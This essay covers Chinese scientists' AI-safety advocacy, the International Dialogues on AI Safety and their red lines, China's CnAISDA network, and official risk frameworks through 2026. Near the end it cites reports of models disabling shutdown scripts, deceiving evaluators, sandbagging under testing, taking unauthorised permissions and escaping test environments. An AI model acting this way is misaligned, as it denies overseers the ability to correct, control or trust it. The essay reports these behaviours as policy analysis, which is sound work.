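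In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This was the largest appeal from inside the industry that year, and it was not aimed at China.

### Who signed what

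| | Pause letter (Mar 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | *Science* paper (2023–24) | Red lines (Sept 2025) | Superintelligence statement (Oct 2025) | The Elders (Mar 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | none known | not listed | co-author | signed | signed | not listed |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | none known | signed | co-author | signed | signed | not listed |
| Xue Lan | none known | not listed | co-author | signed | none known | not listed |
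| Zeng Yi | signed | signed | not listed | signed | none known | signed |

"None known" is a weaker claim than "not listed" because the pause letter and the superintelligence statement are open petitions, where a name could easily be missed. The superintelligence statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026.

A missing name does not always mean a refusal. Zeng did not co-write the paper with the other three, but he had told the Security Council about extinction three months before it appeared, so perhaps nobody invited him. The same could be true of Yao and Xue in the spring of 2023. Yao evidently did not object to short, dramatic texts, because he later signed the most demanding one.

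The short texts are also the weakest evidence of what signatories believe. FLI, like the Center for AI Safety, said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many people were concerned, and a long list of names serves that goal better than close agreement does. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the superintelligence statement, though they presumably have different views of how AI could go wrong.

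Signing can carry risks, though. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the American employees' appeal, shows 267 of the 1,134 signatories as anonymous. Yao used his own name to sign a call for a prohibition that would also apply to Chinese companies, a year after Xi had publicly praised him. In June 2025 he also warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", in a remark that MIRI quotes, and called for attention to existential risks.

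An essay on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Fu Ying's institute, is more sceptical of such statements. The author describes experts signing declarations and countries then returning to fierce competition, and suspects that defining AI risk has itself become a way for countries to compete. If so, a signature could partly be a bid for influence. That might explain why some institutions sign, but it doesn't explain Zeng well, since he was writing about superintelligence years before doing so brought anyone much influence.

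Xue's views are the least clear of the four. MIRI counts him among the scientists who have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but in the remark it quotes, he complains that international agreements on AI are too fragmented. Apart from the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, the evidence that he fears extinction is mainly the *Science* paper and his own institute's account of the meeting on Capitol Hill.

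## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

Chinese and Western scientists have met five times since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), for a few days each time, and have produced a joint statement at every meeting. The participants work out the text together, whereas people who sign an open letter usually endorse words that somebody else has written. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all five statements. The signatories recommend far more specific measures than most of the petitions contain, and after some of the meetings they took the text directly to government officials.

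### How a dialogue works

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting with two Western computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Russell already had academic contacts in China. Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, has won the Turing Award, as has Yao. The four still represent the series publicly, and the Safe AI Forum organises it. The forum began as a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

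Each meeting has at least one partner institution. In Beijing it was BAAI, and in Shanghai the partners were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The guests are computer scientists, scholars of law and governance such as Xue, former diplomats and politicians such as Fu Ying, staff of AI safety organisations and a few people from AI companies.

The Beijing meeting of March 2024 followed the usual order. On the first day, the scientists presented their research, discussed possible regulation and agreed on a statement. On the second, they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai. FAR.AI reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but doesn't name or quote any of them. In Venice that September,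 the scientists again wrote their statement before bringing in the policy people.

This makes IDAIS a Track II dialogue, in which unofficial but well-connected people from different countries hold talks alongside or in place of official diplomacy. Participants can propose things a diplomat couldn't, and no government has to act on their proposals. The organisers don't explain in their published accounts who writes the first draft of a statement or what happens when someone objects, so readers see only the text everyone was willing to sign.

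### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and published its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The full text is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley. The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They cited the risks of terrorists using it to develop weapons of mass destruction and of future systems escaping human control.

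They asked governments to require registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain level of capability, including copies and modified versions of open-source models. Independent auditors would check developers' information security and the safety of their models. Developers would also have to tell the authorities in advance how they expected their systems to behave in outside tests. That is a clever requirement, because a company that repeatedly gets these predictions wrong evidently doesn't understand its own system.

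The signatories also wanted governments to define red lines, with a quick and safe way to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They wanted such broad registration because nobody can switch off copies without knowing where they are. It is hard to see how this would work for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin made a similar call that month in the paper they co-wrote with Bengio.

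The conveners emphasized different things in the press release. Russell said that developers who can't show their systems are safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao called for the global community to work together. All three had signed the same text, which is closer to Russell's position than the quotations from Zhang and Yao suggest.

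### Beijing, March 2024

Five months later a larger group spent two days at a hotel by the Summer Palace in Beijing. The Ditchley group had asked for red lines without drawing any. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing group proposed five, and described the list as incomplete:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
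- Power seeking: no AI system should take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
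- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

Three of the five red lines concern what a system can do, so a company would cross the first by building a model that could copy itself, even if the model never tried. The signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems stay within the lines, by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Nobody at the time could have proved this for a large language model.

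The wording is loose in places. An AI agent that opens a cloud computing account to finish a task gains resources, and the word "unduly" leaves it unclear whether that is a breach. The deception line is narrower than its name, because a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund wouldn't cross it.

The signatories also wanted countries to adopt common standards. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets, in effect a trade sanction. Xue and Fu Ying both signed this when the United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips. Bengio's summary, in a Financial Times report reprinted by Today in the Markets, was that governments around the world should impose the red lines.

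### Venice, September 2024

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the third meeting, in Venice, turned to the institutions that would be needed. In economics, a public good benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so people tend to pay too little. The Ditchley group had already used the phrase in English, but their Chinese version used only "common interest" (共同利益). The Chinese version of the Venice statement used the economists' term, 公共产品.

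The first of three proposals was for emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would meet in an international body and agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response.

The second was a safety assurance framework. The signatories proposed early-warning thresholds, set where a model's abilities might be nearing one of the Beijing red lines. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince scientists the design is safe, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before any further training. After release, automatic checks would shut a model down if someone ran it under conditions the safety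 case didn't cover. The signatories also suggested giving AI engineers a personal duty to the public, like the one doctors and lawyers have.

The third proposal, verification research, is the most relevant to relations between China and the West. If two countries agree to limit something, each needs to know whether the other is complying, without either handing over its secrets. The signatories wanted research into audits, tamper-evident software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, so that states might one day check each other's large training runs. They asked governments and philanthropists to pay for this through international funds amounting to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. This statement dropped the demand for a third of research budgets that both earlier ones had made.

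### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting was about deception and loss of control. The participants wrote that certain existing AI systems were already both able and inclined to work against the safety measures of the people who built them, and they gave examples and case studies. In Beijing, sixteen months earlier, they had treated deception as something to prevent.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises three demands. Developers of advanced models should have to carry out safety evaluations, let testers attack their systems and monitor them before and after release. Countries should agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards. Researchers should work on systems that are "safe by design", instead of adding safety measures at the end. Most of this was in the earlier statements, so the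 main new element was the evidence about deception.

As in Beijing, the scientists then presented their text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

### London, April 2026

The fifth group met at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its statement moved to a different subject, and is mostly about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who might use AI to attack computer systems or make pathogens. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the full text in English and Chinese.

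The signatories predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities "within the next year", that is, by April 2027. They thought some damage was already likely. They wrote that frontier AI systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and could finish in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks.

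The signatories' central proposal on cyberattacks was a set of capability thresholds agreed between governments and developers. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its release might be delayed. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could repair the weaknesses first, and users of the most dangerous models would have to prove their identity. The signatories wanted a legal compact for the thresholds because they didn't think voluntary commitments were enough. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models, which a developer can't take back once people have downloaded them.

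On biology, they wrote that in two years AI systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on some relevant tasks, including laboratory troubleshooting. They asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, so that nobody could simply buy the ingredients of a pathogen. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they admitted that this would only delay misuse.

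In the English version, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but the official Chinese translation gives the figures as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, presumably by mistake.

### From loss of control to misuse

All five statements mention both misuse and loss of control, but the emphasis shifts a lot. The Ditchley group gave them similar weight. Of the five red lines in the Beijing statement, only the one on weapons was mainly about misuse, and the other four were about systems acting by themselves. The Shanghai statement was almost entirely about loss of control. In London, the signatories mentioned loss of control once, near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead" that cyberattacks should warn us about.

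The time horizon also got shorter. At Ditchley Park the signatories expected an existential risk "in the coming decades", and in Beijing "within our lifetimes". In Venice they wrote that catastrophic risks could arrive at any time. The one-year prediction from London is about cyberattacks, a smaller danger, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The Chinese participants probably hadn't stopped worrying about loss of control. Six months before London, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had both signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The shift was probably due in part to the growing urgency of the cyber threat, and diplomacy may also have played a role. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals to have the capabilities of a state, so they can discuss misuse without having to restrain their own AI companies very much. The London signatories described the issue as a "common threat"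 for which the United States and China had a particular responsibility.

The phrase "red lines" doesn't appear in the London text. One of the Beijing group's red lines was that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. Two years later, the London group described systems that could execute attacks that used to take specialists weeks. They didn't say whether anyone had crossed the red line, even though systems were getting close to it, and that silence makes it a weak deterrent.

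### Who signed from China

The organisers list the signatories with their employers, so readers can count how many at the first four meetings worked at mainland Chinese institutions.

| Meeting | From Chinese institutions | All signatories | Chinese AI companies represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 4 | 19 | none |
| Beijing, 2024 | 13 | 24 | Zhipu AI, ByteDance, RealAI |
| Venice, 2024 | 11 or 12 | 31 or 33 | Zhipu AI |
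| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 | 32 | StepFun, RealAI |

The Venice figures depend on which list is used. Zhang Ya-Qin is missing from the list IDAIS published, but FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* marks him as a signatory. Tsinghua University's English report, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), lists Yao and Zhang among the London signatories.

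The four Chinese signatories at Ditchley Park were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, the founder of BAAI. All four signed again in Beijing, along with Xue, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun and four businessmen: Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Li Hang, who was head of research at ByteDance, Tian Tian of RealAI, and the investor Edward Tian. None of the businessmen signed in Venice, but Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua, did.

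The signatories changed most in Shanghai. Zeng, who had signed the first three statements, isn't on the list of signatories, and neither is anyone from BAAI. The newcomers included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI. Two other newcomers came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Another was Fu Jie, who had complained in 2024 that he couldn't find enough money for safety work. He was by then at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the hosts. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, attended but isn't on the list.

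Much of this turnover probably has more to do with where the meetings were held than with belief. BAAI supplied three signatories when it hosted the meeting and none when Shanghai institutions did.

Twenty-five people from Chinese institutions signed at least one of the first four statements, and five of them worked for AI companies. RealAI sells safeguards, so its chief executive had less to lose by signing than a developer of large models would. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu signed. The statements also don't commit the signatories' employers to anything, so ByteDance took on no obligation when its head of research signed a call for mandatory registration.

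### Did governments use the statements?

After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements as a reference in drawing up policies and regulations. FAR.AI published the remark in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Zhang is in a good position to know, but he is one of the four conveners and didn't name any policies.

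*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, cites both the Ditchley and the Beijing statements in footnotes. This is the clearest trace of them in an official text. The footnotes show that people at the agency had read the statements, but not that any government had adopted them.

Some Chinese documents resemble the IDAIS statements, but the dates make it hard to credit IDAIS. The closest match to the Beijing red lines is the sentence on long-term risks in the 2024 standard on generative AI, which touches on every line except power seeking. The committee issued the standard on 29 February 2024, ten days before the Beijing meeting opened, and the earlier Ditchley statement doesn't mention self-replication or deception. The standard and the red lines most likely drew on the same international research.

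The statement is more likely to have influenced the official framework of September 2024, whose loss-of-control scenario appeared six months after the scientists presented their red lines on replication and power seeking to Chinese officials. But the statement might not be the source, because Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue had described a very similar scenario in their October 2023 paper with Bengio.

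Other official texts are much vaguer. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (July 2024) opens by calling for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The first three terms come from a formula that party leaders had been using for years.

The London signatories and the Chinese leadership differ on open models. In Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi asked how humans should get along with machines that begin to think, and how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions. But his first of four proposals, in the text published by People's Daily (2026), was to encourage open source and sharing. Three months earlier, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed a call for delaying open-weight releases where the risk warranted it.

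The events of September 2026 look more like what the scientists had asked for. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries proposed a system for notifying each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Venice proposals had included incident reporting, and the London group had asked the leading AI powers to share information about threats. However, the idea of a hotline between rivals dates back to the Cold War, so officials could have thought of it without IDAIS.

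Neither government accepted any limit on development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed a slowdown proposed by Anthropic's chief executive as "fearmongering". An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Yet Beijing published an update to its own framework on AI risk at about the same time. It seems willing to plan for accidents and talk about them, a small part of what the scientists have recommended. The two countries have not agreed to anything like the scientists' proposals to license advanced models or penalise countries with weak rules.

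The participants may have had more influence than the texts. The journalist Meaghan Tobin noted that some of the Chinese institutions represented in Venice receive state funding and advise the government. MIRI points out that Yao, Xue and Zeng are all in the leadership of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. An adviser who spent three days arguing about safety cases can bring up the idea in a Beijing meeting without citing anything. Such influence is plausible but almost impossible to prove from outside.

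### The guest list

The obvious objection to IDAIS is that a consensus among people invited because they are worried proves very little. The first meeting aimed to prevent worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction", according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). A scientist who doesn't take the risk of extinction seriously has little reason to attend. The first four lists include neither Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and is the best-known sceptic in the field, nor Zhou Zhihua, Huang's opponent in the 2018 exchange.

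The organisers also sign the IDAIS statements. In Venice, six of the 31 signatories were from the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI or the host, the Berggruen Institute. Including them makes the list look longer, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

The organisers say the dialogues are meant to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for further cooperation, not to serve as a survey. Safe AI Forum states in *Our mission* that it wants to minimise extreme AI risks, so it is not a neutral party. The Beijing signatories pointed to the Cold War, when cooperation between scientists and governments helped to avert nuclear catastrophe. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published by the Berggruen Institute, makes a similar comparison with the scientists' conferences of that period. Those conferences did not need to represent the average physicist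 to be useful, because they let people who could reach their own governments get to know each other and work out what an agreement might look like.

This is a good defence of the meetings. It also suggests reading the Chinese signatures as evidence of what a former vice foreign minister and the director of a national expert committee considered safe to sign alongside Americans while relations between the two countries were poor. In 2024 that included proposals for an international AI safety body and for outside approval before a developer continues to train a powerful model. The signatures don't reveal what most Chinese computer scientists think.

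The defence works less well for how the participants present their conclusions. The Venice signatories wrote that "experts agree" AI surpassing human intelligence is likely in the coming decades. To support that claim about experts in general, they would have needed a survey, or at least some participants who disagreed.

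## From individual warnings to state-backed bodies, 2024 to 2026

Until 2024, the Chinese scientists who warned of AI catastrophe mostly spoke as individuals, and foreign organisations ran most of the campaigns they signed. By February 2025, several of them were leading China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and by September 2026 a Chinese standards committee was writing about models that deceive their testers and refuse to shut down. Observers disagree about how much the scientists did to bring this about.

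### The summer of 2024

The idea of a safety institute came from Britain. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British and American governments announced the first two, which would be public bodies that study advanced AI models and test them for dangerous abilities. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, which mentions the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, think the new institutes prompted a small group of well-connected Chinese experts to want one for China.

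The first sign that China would set up an AI safety institute came in June 2024, during a panel on AI safety at BAAI's annual conference. In response to comments by Max Tegmark, several of the Chinese panellists expressed enthusiasm for a Chinese institute.

A few weeks later Yao spoke in Shanghai at the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main AI event, which Premier Li Qiang also addressed. Yao said people had suddenly found a way to "create a new species" many times more powerful than they were, and asked whether they were sure they could live with it. He expected a lot of destruction, whether from the nature of computers or from malicious people. If people did nothing, he said, "we are going to be eliminated", and there was "absolutely no question" about it. That is a much stronger claim than the one in the *Science* paper he had co-written, which describes extinction as possible.

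The next day Concordia AI hosted a forum at the same conference, where Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Gao Wen joined Yoshua Bengio. Topics included the limits of current safety methods. The same week, several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue Lan as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later in Venice, the IDAIS group used the same phrase in the title of its statement.

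Later in July the Communist Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, where it set out economic and social plans for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", placed near pandemics and cybersecurity. It didn't specify which AI risks the system was for. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", not the risks Yao had discussed. But a senior official from Jiangsu Province, writing about the goal in People's Daily, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. This encouraged some people who wanted a safety institute.

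### Rival bids and a launch in Paris

In the following months several groups seem to have competed to become China's safety institute. Rumours spread, new institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. Zeng was especially active. He had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He later led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which serves the city rather than the country.

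Most of the contenders became part of a single network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event.

By then other governments were losing interest in catastrophic risk. France and India had announced institutes in January, and neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI would be hard to control. In Paris the American vice president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. China was in effect adopting the safety institutes' original purpose as other governments moved away from it.

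The launch document contains six proposals for international cooperation, covering disinformation, terrorist misuse, red lines and help for developing countries. The English version calls for warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) of the same risks, without thresholds. The difference may be due to loose translation, but thresholds might one day constrain companies. The name also differs, with safety before development in English and after it in Chinese.

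Fu Ying became the network's public face. In Paris, and in an opinion piece that month, she described it as equivalent to other countries' institutes. In the piece she also defended open-source models, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find. She was openly disagreeing with Bengio, who had signed the Beijing red lines with her a year before.

### A network run from Tsinghua

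The paper by Singer and colleagues and their later AI Frontiers article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, together identify the main participants.

| Institution | Contribution to CnAISDA |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Yao, Xue and Fu; the network's address and telephone number |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its director, Zhou Bowen; tests of AI models |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Its expert Wei Kai; tests, standards and advice to the industry ministry |
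| BAAI | Its annual conference; some tests |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi |
| China Center for Information Industry Development | Links to industry associations |

Singer and colleagues do not name Zhang Ya-Qin among the leaders. The last institution in the table is an odd choice, because it belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and has done little on AI. They suggest it may provide office support, or may represent development interests among people who mostly advocate safety.

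Tsinghua is central because it has a Turing Award winner, an adviser to the State Council and a former vice foreign minister on the same campus, so it can supply scientific, policy and diplomatic expertise. It was founded under American influence and has always had foreign partners. About 80 per cent of the students at Xue's Schwarzman College come from outside China. Few places in China have as much practice talking to foreigners, which is CnAISDA's main purpose.

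CnAISDA doesn't test models itself. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, whereas Britain's institute had about £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. It is unclear why CnAISDA was given no staff of its own.

One reason for forming a network instead of a new laboratory is that several institutions wanted the job, and a network let the government recognise them all without choosing among them. Another is that CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI already test models, so a new laboratory would have repeated some of their work.

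The third and most convincing reason is growth. China's DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris launch, and within weeks its founder was meeting Li Qiang and Xi. It was not a good time to propose that the state inspect such models for catastrophic risks before release. The other two reasons explain why China has no central testing laboratory, but not why developers had no duty to submit their models to the laboratories it did have. Many observers had expected the "supervision system" from the Third Plenum to do this kind of testing. In 2025 they instead got what the AI Frontiers article called "more of an engagement platform".

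In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with organisations that Washington considers a security concern. The listing doesn't forbid American researchers from talking to BAAI, but it gives them a reason to avoid doing so.

### Into the ministries and the Politburo

The scientists' access improved during 2025, but it was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who briefed the Politburo in April at its second study session on AI. Zheng had not previously spoken in public about the dangers of the most advanced AI. The official summary of the session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

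According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Zheng told the next World AI Conference that July that AI was starting to improve itself and that, once it ran its own training, its development could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had just taught the Politburo about AI, but nobody outside knows whether he also warned its members about loss of control.

At the same conference CnAISDA organised a three-hour session on development and safety, the first of the event's main sessions to focus on safety. Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, told the session that several institutions had set up the network "with the support of the government", the first time an official had said so in public. Yao and Xue both took part. Yao, who had warned the previous month that sufficiently intelligent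 models would deceive people, also joined Geoffrey Hinton in a meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official summary of that meeting mentions safety but names no particular danger.

The other new voice was Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, who warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The session also produced a revised set of voluntary commitments for AI companies.

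### A medium-to-low priority

In November 2025 Yu's own institution, CAICT, published a 58-page report on AI safety, which is the best single piece of evidence about where the scientists' main worry ranked. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the CAICT researchers ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. They gave data leaks from chatbots medium priority because these are common but do limited harm. They ranked loss of control of artificial general intelligence "medium-low" because they rated its severity very high but its near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology low. They still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

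A founding member of CnAISDA ranked the danger that Yao and Zeng warn about below customer-service bots that leak information. The method almost guarantees this result because it ranks a risk lower when the technology isn't ready. That is reasonable for a hazard that people can repair after it appears, but it works badly for one that might be irreversible, because people need to prepare before the technology matures. For example, the method would have ranked nuclear war low in 1940 because nuclear weapons had not yet been developed.

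The report also contained nothing on chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although Yu had raised it four months earlier. According to the report, foreign safety tests tend to look for the most advanced risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT did test 15 Chinese open-source coding models for hacking risks, and found that people without expertise could get working attack code from them in 32.7 per cent of attempts.

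Experts outside CAICT asked for much more that month in a report for the World Internet Conference, which is organised by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report, and its roughly 40 contributors proposed international emergency procedures that would let authorities suspend risky experiments and halt the use of a model. However, the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions hardly mention AI and leave out AI safety. Concordia AI, which works with many of these experts and has no obvious reason to play down their influence, concluded that experts, not top leaders, were still driving the discussion.

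### Xi, the third framework and the talks with Washington

The leaders began to talk about existential risk more in 2026. On 30 April Xue and Zeng were in Washington for a meeting on the subject chaired by Senator Sanders. Both sit on official Chinese committees but could still warn of existential risk in the American legislature, which is a sign of their standing. Xue spoke partly as a worried scholar and partly as an advocate for China, and he also explained Chinese policy. According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, he described a "learning-by-doing" approach that moves from broad principles to basic regulations and then to targeted rules, and that relies on cooperation between government and industry instead of adversarial oversight.

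That spring Zhou Bowen, a scientist from CnAISDA, also took on a more official job at home as chair of a new expert group. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, two cybersecurity bodies and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The vice-chairs' employers suggest that the group will also deal with a good deal of ordinary cybersecurity.

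In May the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Developers must be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times.

Then, in July, Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). His speech contained his first known reference to loss of control (失控, *shikong*) as a risk specific to AI, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin noted in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments. This term is harder to read as a demand for political control or domestic technology than the older official word "controllability". Even so, Arcesati thought it was unclear whether Chinese leaders worry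 about what safety researchers call alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match human ones. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to her to lean towards a broader idea of control that includes protecting human judgement and power.

The government released the third version of its framework on AI risk on 14 September. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the release took place in Jinan, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the most specific official Chinese language on loss of control so far. According to the preface, AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, and people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed human anticipation and control. Zheng had said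 something similar in Shanghai fourteen months earlier, though both could have drawn on the same stock phrases.

The drafters also describe models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. They cite industry reports of models that changed or disabled the script meant to switch them off, and of others that performed worse on purpose once they worked out they were being tested. Other models broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems, which sounds much like the OpenAI escape of July. One of the principles commits China to studying shared international rules for catastrophic AI risks.

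The same passage makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and says regulators should leave room for mistakes. The drafters also list American-style export controls as a safety risk, because such controls could cut China off from chips and software. Their classification uses *anquan* in its widest sense, covering both a runaway AI and a chip embargo.

Economic officials also led the talks with the United States. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the new AI dialogue after meeting He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of the economy. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presents the exchanges as part of trade consultations. In May a specialist had said in Axios's *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing often sent foreign ministry staff who lacked technical knowledge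 to earlier talks. She said she would know the new talks were serious when technical experts attended.

On 10 November, a week before President Trump was due in China to meet Xi again, Bessent said that a dialogue in Shenzhen on "superintelligence" would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China would need people who test models to compare methods, and many of them work in CnAISDA's member institutions. So far the scientists' circle has mostly contributed commentary. Sun Chenghao, of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that an alert system would require the two countries only to accept that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first.

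### Did the scientists move the state?

Singer and colleagues regard CnAISDA as "a significant victory" for a group of policy entrepreneurs, people who work to turn an idea into policy. But they also think the government backed the network mainly because it wanted a place in global AI governance, while growth came first. The two claims are compatible, since Yao can sincerely fear superintelligence while the state finds it useful to have a Turing Award winner with that concern at summits. Few observers doubt the sincerity of the scientists, who have been consistent for years at some risk to themselves, but there is disagreement about the leadership's motives.

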